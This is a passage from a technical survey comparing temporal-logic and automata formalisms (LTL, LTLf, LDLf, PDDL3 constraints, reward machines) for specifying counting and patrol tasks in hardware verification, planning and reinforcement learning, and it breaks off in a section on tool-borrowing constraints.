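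Local variables are memory that the engineer declares inside a regular expression. For example, a variable can increase at each request and decrease at each grant, so that the formula can limit how many requests are waiting. If the variables have a bounded range, they add no expressive power, but they can make formulas much shorter. According to Eisner and Fisman, they raise the complexity of model checking from PSPACE to EXPSPACE. For a language that includes intersection, Lange's result already gives EXPSPACE complexity without local variables.

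Armoni and colleagues report that their compiler's optimisations almost always avoided these worst cases, and that the bottleneck was instead the number of states in the design. The ForSpec model checker was much more efficient than Intel's previous one, even though ForSpec's language could express more.

### Why not just add the bit to the design?

For a single even-step requirement, an engineer can reasonably do without the new syntax. One memory cell can keep track of even and odd steps, and a plain LTL checker can do the rest.

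But the specification then depends on the added bit being correct. If the bit starts out false instead of true, the formula checks the odd steps. If an engineer uses a free input and accidentally writes `G(t ↔ ¬t)`, leaving out the "next", no trace satisfies the condition on `t`, so the implication is true of every design and the checker approves them all. If a reset restarts the sender at an odd step, the bit has to restart with it.

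The bit's location also matters. Armoni and colleagues insist that a component's specification may refer only to its external behaviour. If the bit is inside the sender, the receiver's proof depends on the sender's internals, and redesigning the sender could invalidate the proof. A separate monitoring circuit avoids this, but someone has to maintain and check the circuit too.

A hand-made counter is also harder to reuse. The regular expression starts a new count at every request when it is placed inside `G(req → …)`. A clock bit keeps only one count for the whole run, so the LTL formula needs one case for requests at even steps and another for requests at odd steps. If `p` has to hold at every hundredth step after each request, a formula that uses a single counter modulo 100 needs a hundred such cases.

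Regular expressions can also contain mistakes. Eisner and Fisman's chapter numbers steps from 0 but prints the even-step formula without the first `true`, so the formula requires `p` at steps 1, 3 and 5. Armoni and colleagues offer `ended(true, (true, true)*)` as a test for even steps, but their definition lets a match start anywhere, so the test is true at every step from 2 on. Still, a regular expression puts the whole condition in one line, so a reviewer can find the error without reading the circuit.

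LTL is still widely used to specify requirements, according to *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026). One reason may be that the industrial languages are complicated. ForSpec's full definition of a match relates seven things: the trace, the first and last steps of the stretch being matched, the clock, two reset signals and the regular expression. Vardi wrote in the abstract of a 2021 talk at SPIN, a symposium on model checking, that ForSpec, PSL and SVA were not clean enough for theoretical study.

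## Planning goals for runs that end

A planner is a program that searches for a finite sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A plan therefore has a last step, unlike the run of a chip, which continues until someone switches it off. The planner's user may also want to restrict what happens on the way. *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* describes PDDL3 and LTLf as two of the most popular languages for such restrictions. PDDL3 is a planning language with its own temporal operators. LTLf has the same syntax as LTL, but its formulas are interpreted over finite traces, which gives some of them a quite different meaning.

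### What the last step changes

In LTLf, every step that an operator refers to must exist. `F φ` requires φ at some step up to the last, and `G φ` requires it at every step up to the last. `X φ` is false at the last step, whatever φ is. So at the last step `¬X φ` is true and `X ¬φ` is false, although the two are equivalent in standard LTL. Many papers therefore add a "weak next", `WX φ`, short for `¬X ¬φ`, which requires φ at the next step only if there is one.

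"Always eventually" changes more. At the last step of a run, `F inA` is true only if the robot is in room A at that step, so `GF inA` is true exactly when the robot ends the run in room A. `FG inA` means the same. De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that directly nesting "eventually" and "always" is pointless in LTLf. The patrol formula `GF inA ∧ GF inB` is true only if the robot finishes in both rooms at once, which is impossible. `G(press → F inB)` keeps its meaning because a condition separates the two operators.

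Such conditional formulas can still conflict with each other. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali's *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* gives an example that fits the robot. The robot must visit room A at some point, follow every visit to A with one to B, follow every visit to B with one to A, and never be in both. It can do this on an infinite run by moving between the rooms forever, but no finite run meets all four requirements, because the last visit to either room would have to be followed by another.

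*NeuroSTAR* has a shorter example:

`p ∧ G(p → (X ¬p ∧ XX p))`

On infinite traces, this formula means that `p` holds at every other step, starting with step 0. No finite trace satisfies it, because each step with `p` requires another one two steps later. A finite run can still alternate strictly, and replacing each X with WX gives a formula for that. The NeuroSTAR team also cleaned up four existing benchmarks that pair English requirements with formulas. They removed 18 pairs, or 5.7%, because the formula changed its meaning on finite traces, was wrong, or was trivially true or false.

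The same problem arises in business-process software. In Declare, a system for modelling processes such as order handling, a company lists rules like "every order is followed by an invoice", and the software works out which tasks are allowed next. The rules are LTLf formulas, but their patterns come from a catalogue written for infinite traces. To check whether this matters, De Giacomo and colleagues extend a finite run with infinitely many steps at which only a new proposition, `end`, is true. If a formula has the same value on every finite run and its extension, tools for infinite traces can handle it safely.

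They report that 17 of Declare's 18 standard patterns pass. The exception forbids task b directly after task a. Its simplified form, `G(a → X ¬b)`, also forbids a run from ending with a, which no earlier description of Declare had mentioned. Replacing X with the weak next removes this side effect. The "alternate precedence" pattern seems to have the same problem, although their table lists it as safe. It requires an a between any two b's, but the printed formula applies X after every b, so a run that ends with b fails.

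### Trajectory constraints and what they leave out

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, describe the temporal operators that they added to PDDL, the standard input language of planning competitions. Several of them have short LTLf translations:

| PDDL 3.0 | LTLf |
|---|---|
| `(always φ)` | `G φ` |
| `(sometime φ)` | `F φ` |
| `(at end φ)` | `F(last ∧ φ)` |
| `(within 2 φ)`, counting steps | `φ ∨ X φ ∨ XX φ` |
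| `(sometime-after φ ψ)` | `G(φ → F ψ)` |
| `(at-most-once φ)` | `¬F(φ ∧ F(¬φ ∧ F φ))` |

"At most once" means that φ holds during at most one unbroken interval, so a truck can stay in a city for several steps but cannot return after leaving. De Giacomo and colleagues translate this as `G(φ → φ W ¬φ)`, where W is the weak "until", but that formula is true of every run and so does not rule out a return.

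A user can also mark a constraint as a preference and give it a penalty. The planner may break the constraint if doing so improves the plan's overall score. PDDL 3.0 doesn't allow arbitrary nesting of the temporal operators, and even if it did, the constraints would still be expressible in LTLf.

LTLf expresses exactly the star-free languages. Besides alternation with overlapping labels, De Giacomo and Vardi list two tasks that are therefore out of reach. One is that the run has an even number of steps, `(true; true)*`, where the semicolon means "followed by". The other is that φ holds at some point after an even number of steps:

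`(true; true)*; φ; true*`

Suppose a ferry crosses a river at every step and has to unload at some point on the bank where it started. If the trace doesn't record which bank the ferry is on, LTLf cannot express this task, for the same reason that LTL cannot express that a proposition eventually holds at an odd position.

Some planning users also want to constrain a plan with a small program, such as "repeat these three actions until the shelf is empty". De Giacomo and Vardi point out in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces* that such constraints are typically regular expressions, and that LTLf is not expressive enough for them.

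### LDLf: regular expressions as operators

De Giacomo and Vardi proposed linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf) in 2013 to close this gap. They thought people avoided plain regular expressions because the notation seemed too low-level and had no direct way to write "and" or "not". LDLf keeps the logical connectives and puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators.

The definitions below follow De Giacomo and Favorito (2021), in *Compositional Approach to Translate LTLf/LDLf into Deterministic Finite Automata*. A run of n steps has n + 1 positions, one before each step and one after the last. A path expression ρ describes how to get from one position to a later one:

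- A condition such as `press` or `true` reads one step, which must satisfy it.
- A test `φ?` reads nothing, and succeeds if the formula φ is true at the current position.
- `ρ₁ + ρ₂` follows either expression, `ρ₁; ρ₂` follows one and then the other, and `ρ*` repeats ρ any number of times, including none.

Formulas combine `tt` (true) and `ff` (false) using the usual connectives and one new operator, `⟨ρ⟩φ`, which is true at a position if ρ can lead from there to a position where φ is true. Its counterpart `[ρ]φ`, short for `¬⟨ρ⟩¬φ`, requires φ to be true at every position that ρ can lead to. These operators closely resemble ForSpec's `follows by` and `triggers`, except that φ starts one step later, after the last step that ρ reads.

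The abbreviation `end` stands for `[true]ff`. This says that `ff` holds after reading any further step, which is possible only if no step is left. So `⟨ρ⟩end` means that the whole rest of the run matches ρ. The light-flipping task becomes:

`⟨((¬press)*; press; (¬press)*; press)*; (¬press)*⟩end`

The six-step runs `baabab` and `baabaa`, where `a` is a press and `b` is any other step, differ only in the last step. The first has three presses and the second has four. The table lists the positions that the path expression can reach from the start.

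| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three presses: step just read | | b | a | a | b | a | b |
| Reachable? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Four presses: step just read | | b | a | a | b | a | a |
| Reachable? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

The expression can stop at any position where the number of presses so far is even. `end` is true only at position 6, and the expression can stop there in the run with four presses but not in the other. The formula is therefore true of the run with four presses and false of the other.

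Other tasks have shorter formulas. `⟨(true; true)*⟩end` requires an even number of steps, `⟨(true; true)*; unload⟩tt` is the ferry's task, and `⟨(camA; camB)*⟩end` is the task with the overlapping cameras. LTLf's operators can also be translated into LDLf. For example, `φ U ψ` becomes `⟨(φ?; true)*⟩(ψ ∧ ¬end)`, where the test `φ?` checks φ before each step. LDLf can express exactly the regular languages.

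The 2013 paper has no position after the last step and translates an expression ρ as `⟨ρ⟩last`, which leaves the final step unread. With that definition, the formula would reject the run with four presses because it would count only the first three. In their paper on synthesis, De Giacomo and Vardi avoid this by assuming that every run ends with an extra marker step.

### Why negation stays cheap

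Deciding whether any run satisfies a given LDLf formula is PSPACE-complete, just as for LTLf. The problem is at least that hard because planning in STRIPS, which is itself PSPACE-complete, can be translated into it. STRIPS is a simple formalism in which each action has preconditions and makes certain facts true or false. De Giacomo and Vardi turn a STRIPS problem into one LTLf formula that is satisfiable exactly when a plan exists. If `goB` marks a step that the robot reached by moving to room B, `G(X goB → inHall)` expresses the precondition and `G(X goB → X inB)` the effect. Other parts of the formula keep facts that an action doesn't affect unchanged, allow one action per step, fix the initial situation and require the goal to hold eventually.

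The upper bound comes from translating the LDLf formula into an alternating automaton whose states are essentially the parts of the formula. For "or" the automaton chooses one part to check, and for "and" it splits into copies that must all accept. It unrolls a star much like an "until", replacing `⟨ρ*⟩φ` with `φ ∨ ⟨ρ⟩⟨ρ*⟩φ`. Negation adds almost nothing to the automaton's size, because one can push it inwards, exchanging "and" with "or" and `⟨ρ⟩` with `[ρ]`, until it stands only in front of propositions. The number of states is then proportional to the length of the formula. A program can guess a satisfying run one step at a time while storing only the set of parts that still need checking, so polynomial memory is enough.

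Adding complement directly to regular expressions makes them far harder to analyze. Even for star-free expressions, deciding whether any word matches is nonelementary. The usual way to complement an automaton is to make it deterministic and swap its accepting and non-accepting states. Concatenation then makes it nondeterministic again, because the first part may end at more than one point. Each further complement can therefore make the automaton exponentially larger again.

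LDLf avoids this because its negation applies to formulas, which concern the rest of the run up to its fixed end. In an expression like `ρᶜ; σ`, the complement applies to a stretch of the run whose end is not yet fixed. An automaton would have to guess that end and check that no match of ρ ends there. An alternating automaton could track each possible match in a separate copy, but the copies run independently, so nothing ensures that they guess the same end.

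It follows that some star-free expressions are enormously shorter than any equivalent LTLf formula, although the two notations express the same tasks.

Smith and Vardi (2025) point out in *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that the 2013 construction also has a gap, because it never finishes on the formula `⟨p**⟩ff`. After the construction unrolls the outer star, it must match the inner star, which can match nothing, so it returns to the original formula without having read a step. Smith and Vardi replace the path expressions with nondeterministic automata, which can be exponentially shorter. Standard algorithms convert any path expression into such an automaton. In their logic, ALDLf, the two-state machine for an even number of presses can go inside the brackets. The automata can also read the trace backwards, so a formula can refer to the past. ALDLf expresses the same tasks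 as LDLf, and satisfiability remains in PSPACE.

### Getting the goal into a planner

Most planners can only search for a way to reach a goal situation, so researchers compile temporal constraints into the planning problem. *When Automata Meet Streams* (Zaman and Neary, 2026) does this for robots whose planners generate grasps, positions and paths during the search. Their program translates each LTLf constraint into a deterministic automaton and adds the automaton's state to the facts the planner tracks. Every action gets extra effects that update this state, and the goal requires all automata to accept. If an action makes a constraint impossible to satisfy, it also deletes a fact called `Valid`, which the goal requires and no action can restore. The planner can then abandon that branch before computing its geometry.

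This method does not require the automata to be counter-free. If the planning problem records presses as facts, the automaton for an even number of presses would compile in the same way. Deleting `Valid` would never help, because one more press can always repair an odd count, so the planner could only check at the end whether the count was even.

A user can also do this by hand. They give the press action a conditional effect that flips a fact `odd`, and they include `¬odd` in the goal. The fact `odd` is a memory bit, and it fits naturally in a planning problem because such problems are already written by listing facts and effects.

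*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) adds bits more systematically, for goals written in PPLTL, a logic that looks back from the last step with operators such as "yesterday" and "since". Instead of building an automaton, the compilation uses these bits to track the truth of parts of the formula, and it stays polynomial in size. But PPLTL, too, expresses only the star-free languages, so none of the bits can be a parity bit.

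De Giacomo and Favorito built Lydia, which they describe as the first scalable tool for turning full LDLf formulas into deterministic automata. It works from the innermost parts of a formula outwards and shrinks each automaton before combining it with others. In theory, nested stars can make this method nonelementary, and the final automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. In practice, on 24 formulas about the game Nim, with five minutes for each, Lydia finished 19, the rival tool Lisa 16, and a method that goes through first-order logic only one. On the largest counter benchmarks, Lydia ran out of memory where Lisa succeeded. All these benchmarks were LTLf formulas that Lydia first translated into LDLf, so they are weak evidence of its speed on tasks that need LDLf's extra expressive power.

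LDLf also appears in answer set programming, a form of logic programming for search problems. *Computational methods for Dynamic Answer Set Programming* (2025) discusses it and its translations into automata. LTLf remains the more common target. NeuroSTAR and Zaman and Neary's compiler use it, as does `ltlfsynt`, a program in the automata toolkit Spot that builds controllers from specifications.

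### Quantifying over the beginnings of a run

Constructing a controller is harder than planning when the environment also acts. The agent controls some propositions and the environment controls the others, so the agent needs a strategy that satisfies the formula whatever the environment does. For LTLf and LDLf, an algorithm can translate the formula into a deterministic automaton and work backwards from its accepting states. In each round, it adds the states from which the agent has a move that leads into the set already found, whatever the environment does. The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for both logics, meaning that it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The extra expressive power of LDLf again does not raise the complexity class.

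LTL on infinite traces has the same worst-case complexity, but there the algorithm has to make a Büchi automaton deterministic, which is notoriously difficult in practice. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, avoid that step by describing an infinite run through its finite beginnings. If Φ is an LTLf formula, LTLf+ has four ways to apply it:

- `∀Φ`: every beginning satisfies Φ.
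- `∃Φ`: some beginning does.
- `∀∃Φ`: infinitely many beginnings do.
- `∃∀Φ`: all beginnings do from some point on.

These can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The patrol task, which makes no sense in LTLf, becomes `∀∃ F(last ∧ inA) ∧ ∀∃ F(last ∧ inB)`, which means that infinitely many beginnings end in room A and infinitely many end in room B. PPLTL+ does the same with PPLTL formulas. Constructing a controller from a PPLTL+ formula takes singly exponential time, but translating an LTL formula into PPLTL+ can make it exponentially longer. Deciding satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for LTLf+, compared with PSPACE-complete for LTL and PPLTL+.

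Aminof and colleagues prove that both logics express exactly the same tasks as LTL, so neither can express Wolper's even-step condition. Later work has mostly been on algorithms. *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) and *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) present methods for constructing controllers, and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* translates LTL formulas into LTLf+.

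The limit comes from the formulas about the beginnings, not from the quantifiers. Aminof and colleagues note that with LDLf in place of LTLf, the same construction covers all omega-regular tasks. The even-step condition becomes `∀ [(true; true)*](end ∨ ⟨p⟩tt)`, which requires `p` to hold at each even step of every beginning. Putting `∃∀` in front of the LDLf formula for an even number of presses on finite runs extends the condition to infinite runs. From some point on, every beginning must contain an even number of presses, which is possible only if the robot eventually stops pressing and the total is even.

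## Training a reinforcement-learning agent on a counting task

Unlike a planner, which knows in advance what its actions do, a reinforcement-learning agent has to find out by trial and error. Its only guide to the task is the reward, a number it receives after each action. Suppose the robot has to press the button in room A an even, non-zero number of times and then leave by the exit. There is no warning light this time, so nothing the robot can see shows the count.

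### Rewards on the visible state

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions and, for each state and action, a probability for every possible next state. These probabilities do not depend on earlier states or actions. A Markovian reward function assigns each transition a number that likewise depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises its expected return. The return is the sum of all rewards in a run, with the reward at step t usually multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1.

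Two visible states are enough for this task: room A and the exit. In room A the robot can press, which keeps it there, or leave, which ends the run. The designer of a Markovian reward therefore has two numbers to choose, x for a press and y for leaving. A run with n presses has the return

`x(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹) + γⁿy = x/(1 − γ) + γⁿ(y − x/(1 − γ))`

Since γⁿ shrinks as n grows, each extra press always raises the return, always lowers it, or never changes it. The same is true without discounting, when the return is nx + y. But two presses should score higher than either one or three, so no choice of x and y works.

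The robot also needs memory to carry out the task. A stationary policy chooses its action from the current state alone, so in room A it can only press with a fixed probability q and leave otherwise. It succeeds with probability q²/(1 + q), which is about 43% for q = 0.9. This probability approaches one half as q approaches 1, but at q = 1 the robot never leaves and always fails.

An LTL formula can refer to the whole trace, but it cannot express this task either, because it cannot distinguish n presses from n + 1 once n exceeds its nesting depth. It can express the requirement that the number be non-zero, as `F press`.

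### A small reward machine

Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward at every step. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) defines it by a finite set of states, with a starting state and some terminal states, and two functions. Both functions take the machine's current state and the set of propositions true at that step. One returns the machine's next state and the other the reward.

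The counting task needs three states besides the terminal one:

| Machine state | At a press | At the exit |
|---|---|---|
| "none" (start) | go to "odd", reward 0 | stop, reward 0 |
| "odd" | go to "even", reward 0 | stop, reward 0 |
| "even" | go to "odd", reward 0 | stop, reward 1 |

"None" and "even" have to be separate because zero presses should earn no reward. Without discounting, every successful run has a return of 1 and every other run has a return of 0. With discounting, a success after n presses has a return of γⁿ, so the agent prefers two presses to four, although both are correct. A failed run still has a lower return than either.

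### What the agent now learns on

The reward depends on the past if the state describes only the room, but adding the machine's state removes that dependence. Each pair of room state and machine state is a state of a new MDP, the product of the room and the machine. Each action moves the robot in the room, and the resulting label updates the machine's state. An ordinary learning algorithm can then treat the pair as the current state.

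For γ = 0.9, the table gives the expected return of each action in room A if the robot acts optimally afterwards.

| Product state | Press | Leave | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (room A, "none") | 0.81 | 0 | press |
| (room A, "odd") | 0.9 | 0 | press |
| (room A, "even") | 0.81 | 1 | leave |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates these six numbers from experience. The resulting policy is stationary on the product, but it has memory in the original world because it chooses different actions in the same room.

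The policy therefore has to take both the machine's state and the room's state as input. If the designer used the machine only to compute rewards and hid its state from the agent, a stationary policy would still succeed less than half the time. Li and colleagues point out that the agent can track the machine's state itself if it has the labelling function, which determines which propositions are true at each step.

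In their own work, the agent has to learn that function from a fixed set of labelled runs and then computes its own rewards from the predicted labels. This worked on an image-based grid world and a simulated robot arm, with tasks such as reaching several coloured objects in a fixed order. An error in the learned function would matter more in a parity task. Suppose the function misses one of the robot's first two presses. The machine is then in its "odd" state, so the robot presses a third time and leaves after an odd number of presses. If the task were "at least two presses", the extra press would do no harm.

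### Finite beginnings and infinite tails

How reward machines compare with temporal logic depends on whether runs end. Li and colleagues write that reward machines subsume LTLf and regular expressions, which describe runs that end. For runs that go on for ever, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) prove in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that LTL can express an objective that no reward machine can.

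On finite runs, a reward machine can simulate any finite automaton, whether or not it is counter-free. It gives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton moves from a non-accepting state to an accepting one, and −1 whenever it moves from an accepting state to a non-accepting one. Without discounting, accepted runs have a return exactly 1 higher than rejected runs. The construction works for every regular language, including those that LTLf cannot express.

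On infinite runs, discounting gives rewards in the distant future almost no weight. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, two runs that agree for the first hundred steps have returns less than 0.001 apart, even though the agent may patrol both rooms for ever in one run and stop patrolling at step 101 in the other.

Therefore, no discounted reward machine can give every run that satisfies `GF inA ∧ GF inB` a higher return than every run that does not. Suppose one could. Then a run that patrols for ever would have a higher return than a run that does not. If we keep a long enough beginning of each run and swap what follows, so that the first run stops patrolling and the second starts, the returns barely change. The first run still has the higher return, even though only the second now satisfies the formula.

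The table shows which formalisms can separate the successful runs from the others.

| Task | LTL | Discounted reward machine | Omega-regular automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit after an even, non-zero number of presses | no | yes | yes |
| Patrol both rooms for ever | yes | no | yes |
| Patrol both rooms for ever and make the total number of presses even | no | no | yes |

Omega-regular automata cover all three because they combine finite memory for the count with an acceptance condition for the infinite tail. But their memory is finite, so a task such as "press as often as you visit room B" needs a machine with a counter or a stack.

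### Learning an omega-regular objective in one long run

To train an agent on an LTL objective, researchers usually translate the formula into an automaton, build its product with the MDP and choose rewards on the product. Only the first step involves LTL, so the rest also works for counting tasks if the designer starts with an automaton. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, objects that the existing methods with optimality guarantees need too much data and that it is unclear how to set their key parameters in practice.

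Most such methods use discounted rewards and regularly reset the world to its starting state. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, consider this a poor fit for objectives about infinite runs. A discount factor close to 1 reduces the bias towards early rewards but makes learning slow and unstable. How close to 1 it has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities. Their method instead maximises the average reward per step, and the agent learns in a single run without resets.

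The learning algorithm, Differential Q-learning, maintains an estimate r̄ of the best achievable average reward and an estimate Q(s, a) of how good action a is in state s. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the error

`δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)`

and moves both Q(s, a) and r̄ a little in the direction of the error. Subtracting r̄ does the job of the discount factor, because it keeps the values from growing without limit.

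The algorithm's convergence guarantee requires what Kazemi and colleagues call a communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The product may lack this property even if the world has it. Suppose the objective is `FG inA`, which requires the robot to stay in room A forever from some point on. A Büchi automaton for this formula has to guess when that point has come, and if the robot leaves room A after the guess, the automaton enters a failed state it can never leave. The robot can walk back into the room, but the product cannot return to its earlier states. Without resets, one exploratory step out of room A after the guess would end all useful learning.

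Kazemi and colleagues therefore restrict the method to absolute liveness objectives. A satisfiable formula φ expresses such an objective if it is equivalent to `F φ`, so a run that satisfies φ still satisfies it if we add any finite prefix. No early mistake rules out satisfying φ, and an automaton that returns to its starting state after a mistake can still evaluate the rest of the run correctly. For these objectives, Kazemi and colleagues construct reward machines whose product with a communicating world is also communicating.

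A repeating version of the counting task is of this kind, but the original is not, because one extra press at the beginning turns success into failure. In the repeating version, the exit leads back into room A, and the robot must infinitely often leave after an even, non-zero number of presses since it last left. Extra steps at the beginning can spoil only the first of these rounds. LTL cannot express this version either. In the two-player game from the proof about seven and eight presses, Duplicator can play each round of presses separately, so the game cannot distinguish a robot that always presses 2ᵏ − 1 times from one that always presses 2ᵏ times.

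For this small example, the three-state machine can return to "none" at each exit instead of stopping. The best policy then repeats "press, press, leave" and earns an average reward of one third per step. A robot that presses four times before each exit also satisfies the objective, but it earns only one fifth per step.

When the automaton is nondeterministic, the agent in the product makes the automaton's guesses as part of its own actions, without knowing what will happen later. With some automata, this can give the agent a lower chance of success in the product than in the original MDP. Kazemi and colleagues use automata for which the two chances are equal in every MDP, and such an automaton exists for every omega-regular objective.

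In the researchers' experiments, the method reliably found optimal policies in cases where earlier methods failed because the product was not communicating. When they allowed the earlier methods to use resets, the new method's training time was still competitive. They also extended the method to a second goal, so that an agent can, for example, save energy as far as the main objective permits.

### Seventeen ways to rank policies

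Subramani and colleagues compare formalisms by the ways they can rank policies, rather than by the runs they can separate, as this report has done so far. In a given environment, an objective puts all policies in order, possibly with ties. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, it can produce every ordering that the other can. They chose orderings because training often stops before it reaches an optimal policy, and a correct ordering can still guide it towards better ones. They compared 17 formalisms and determined, for all 289 ordered pairs, whether the first is at least as expressive as the second.

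With a reward machine, a policy's score is its expected discounted return, whereas with LTL it is the probability that the policy's run satisfies the formula. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy has only one possible run, so its LTL score is either 0 or 1. An LTL objective must therefore tie at least two of any three such policies. A Markovian reward can rank all three strictly. For example, if the robot can always press, always wait or always wave, a reward of 1 for each press, 0 for each wait and −1 for each wave ranks the policies in that order.

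This limit comes from scoring each run as either true or false, not from star-freeness. If we replace the formula with an omega-regular automaton that can count modulo any number, each run still either passes or fails, so the same proof applies.

For the opposite direction, Subramani and colleagues use an environment much like the button room. The robot can stay in room A or leave for good, and the formula is `G ¬exit`. A robot that never leaves scores 1. A robot that leaves with any fixed probability α > 0 at each step eventually leaves with probability 1, so it scores 0. The formula therefore ranks "never leave" first and ties all the other policies.

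No reward machine can rank "never leave" first and all policies with a positive per-step probability α of leaving equal to one another. When α is tiny, the robot probably stays for a very long time, and discounting makes later rewards almost irrelevant. The expected return therefore approaches that of "never leave" as α approaches 0. If all positive values of α have the same expected return, "never leave" must have that return too. A machine that gives a reward of −1 for leaving ranks "never leave" first, but it gives the other policies different expected returns. With γ = 0.9, leaving at once has an expected return of −1, while leaving with probability 0.01 per step has an expected return of about −0.09.

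This second limit arises because the expected return is continuous in the policy, so a small change in the policy can change the return only slightly. It is also unrelated to counting, since `G ¬exit` is among the simplest star-free properties and extra machine states would not help.

One of their other examples does involve parity, but only for two choices. The robot starts in room A or room B at random and changes rooms at every step, whatever it does. In each room its policy is either to press or not to press, and it should press in exactly one of the two. A Markovian reward cannot express this. The policy has no influence on when the robot is in which room, so the expected return is the sum of one contribution from each room. The two correct policies together then have the same total as the two incorrect ones, "press in both" and "press in neither", so they cannot both score higher than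 both of those. LTL has no difficulty, because two steps are enough to check:

`(press ∧ X ¬press) ∨ (¬press ∧ X press)`

Reward machines can also express this ordering, but LTL and reward machines can each express objectives that the other cannot. A function that assigns an arbitrary real number to each infinite run can express everything that either can. However, Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are intractable to optimise in general.

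The comparison considers only stationary policies, because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce these. This restriction can hide the difference between parity and simpler tasks. In the button room, a stationary policy that presses with probability q leaves after an even, non-zero number of presses with probability q²/(1 + q). It satisfies the LTL formula `F press ∧ F exit` with probability q. Both probabilities increase with q for q < 1 and are 0 at q = 1. The two tasks therefore rank stationary policies in the same order, although no LTL formula expresses the parity task.

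The difference appears when policies have memory. The policy "press once, then leave" satisfies the formula but fails the counting task. Subramani and colleagues note that their negative results carry over to policies with memory, because a formalism that cannot produce an ordering on some policies still cannot produce it when more policies are added. Some of their positive results do not carry over.

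### The goals behind a theorem about world models

LTL also appears in theorems about agents in general. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent is good enough at many goals stated in a small fragment of LTL, one can work out its environment's transition probabilities from its choices alone.

A basic goal is to be in one of a set of states, or to take one of a set of actions, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the longest sequence is the depth. Sequences can be joined with "or". To write "eventually g, and then the rest" in LTL, Richens and colleagues use "until":

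`¬g U (g ∧ rest)`

With `F(g ∧ rest)`, an agent that reached g and then failed at the next goal could return to g and try again. Under the formula with "until", only the first arrival at g counts, so the agent cannot retry by returning to g.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed and communicating environment with at least two actions. For every goal of depth at most n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible one. If p is the true probability of some transition, one can then recover an estimate whose error is at most

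`√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))`

The proof gives the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose each press opens a hatch with probability 0.3, and the agent will try ten times, closing the hatch after each success. The first goal is to start by pressing and then have the hatch open at most k times in the ten tries. The second is to start by waiting and then have it open more than k times. An optimal agent picks the likelier goal, so its first action shows which goal it chose. For k = 2, the hatch opens at most twice with probability 38%, so the agent waits. For k = 3, it opens at most three times with probability 65%, so the agent presses. The switch at 3 gives the estimate 3/10. A true probability of 0.27 would lead to the same switch, and distinguishing it from 0.3 requires more tries.

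These goals require counting only up to a fixed number. "At most three times in ten tries" can be written as a list of 176 outcome sequences joined by "or", and "more than three times" as a list of the other 848. Ten tries correspond to a depth of 21, for which the theorem's bound on the error is about 0.145 if the agent is optimal. Even "an even number of times in ten tries" would fit into the fragment, as a list of 512 sequences, and it would fall outside only if the number of tries had no limit.

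The limit on LTL's expressive power therefore doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof needs only goals that LTL can express. A richer goal language would add goals at which the agent has to succeed, which would make the theorem's assumption harder to meet. LTL's ability to describe infinite tails doesn't matter either, because a finite beginning of the run is always enough to achieve a goal in the fragment.

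In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which the agent still did well on average. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that the assumption cannot hold at every depth for an agent that is not optimal and chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone, because for any δ below 1 it misses the required success rate on some sufficiently deep goal.

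Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. They use the same fragment of LTL to compare "exactly r times in n tries" with "exactly r + 1 times", which again needs only bounded counting. For transitions that pass the test, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from a term that depends on δ. But the test requires the true transition probability as an input, so it can check an agent's knowledge only where someone already knows that probability.

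The recovered probabilities describe the environment and do not depend on the language of the goals. In a world where the exit leads back to room A, a planner could combine them with the three-state reward machine to compute a policy for the counting task. The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain these probabilities, but not that the agent uses them to plan. An agent that accepts only goals from the fragment could not receive the counting task as a goal, because no formula in the fragment expresses it.

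## Equal numbers, permanent options and comparisons between runs

A regular expression, a memory bit or a reward machine is enough to specify an even number of button presses. None of them can specify that the robot has returned every borrowed tool by the end of a run, that it always remains possible to stop the robot, or that outsiders cannot work out a secret from what they see. The first of these needs unlimited memory, but more memory doesn't help with the other two because they aren't conditions on single runs.

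### Every borrowed tool comes back

Suppose the robot borrows tools from a store. Let `t` stand for a step at which it takes a tool, `r` for a step at which it returns one, and `n` for any other step. The trace doesn't record which tool. A finite run is correct if the robot never returns more tools than it has taken and has returned every tool by the end. So `ttrr` and `trtr` are correct, but `ttr` is not. The formula `G(take → F return)` is true of all three, because one return satisfies the requirement for every take before it.

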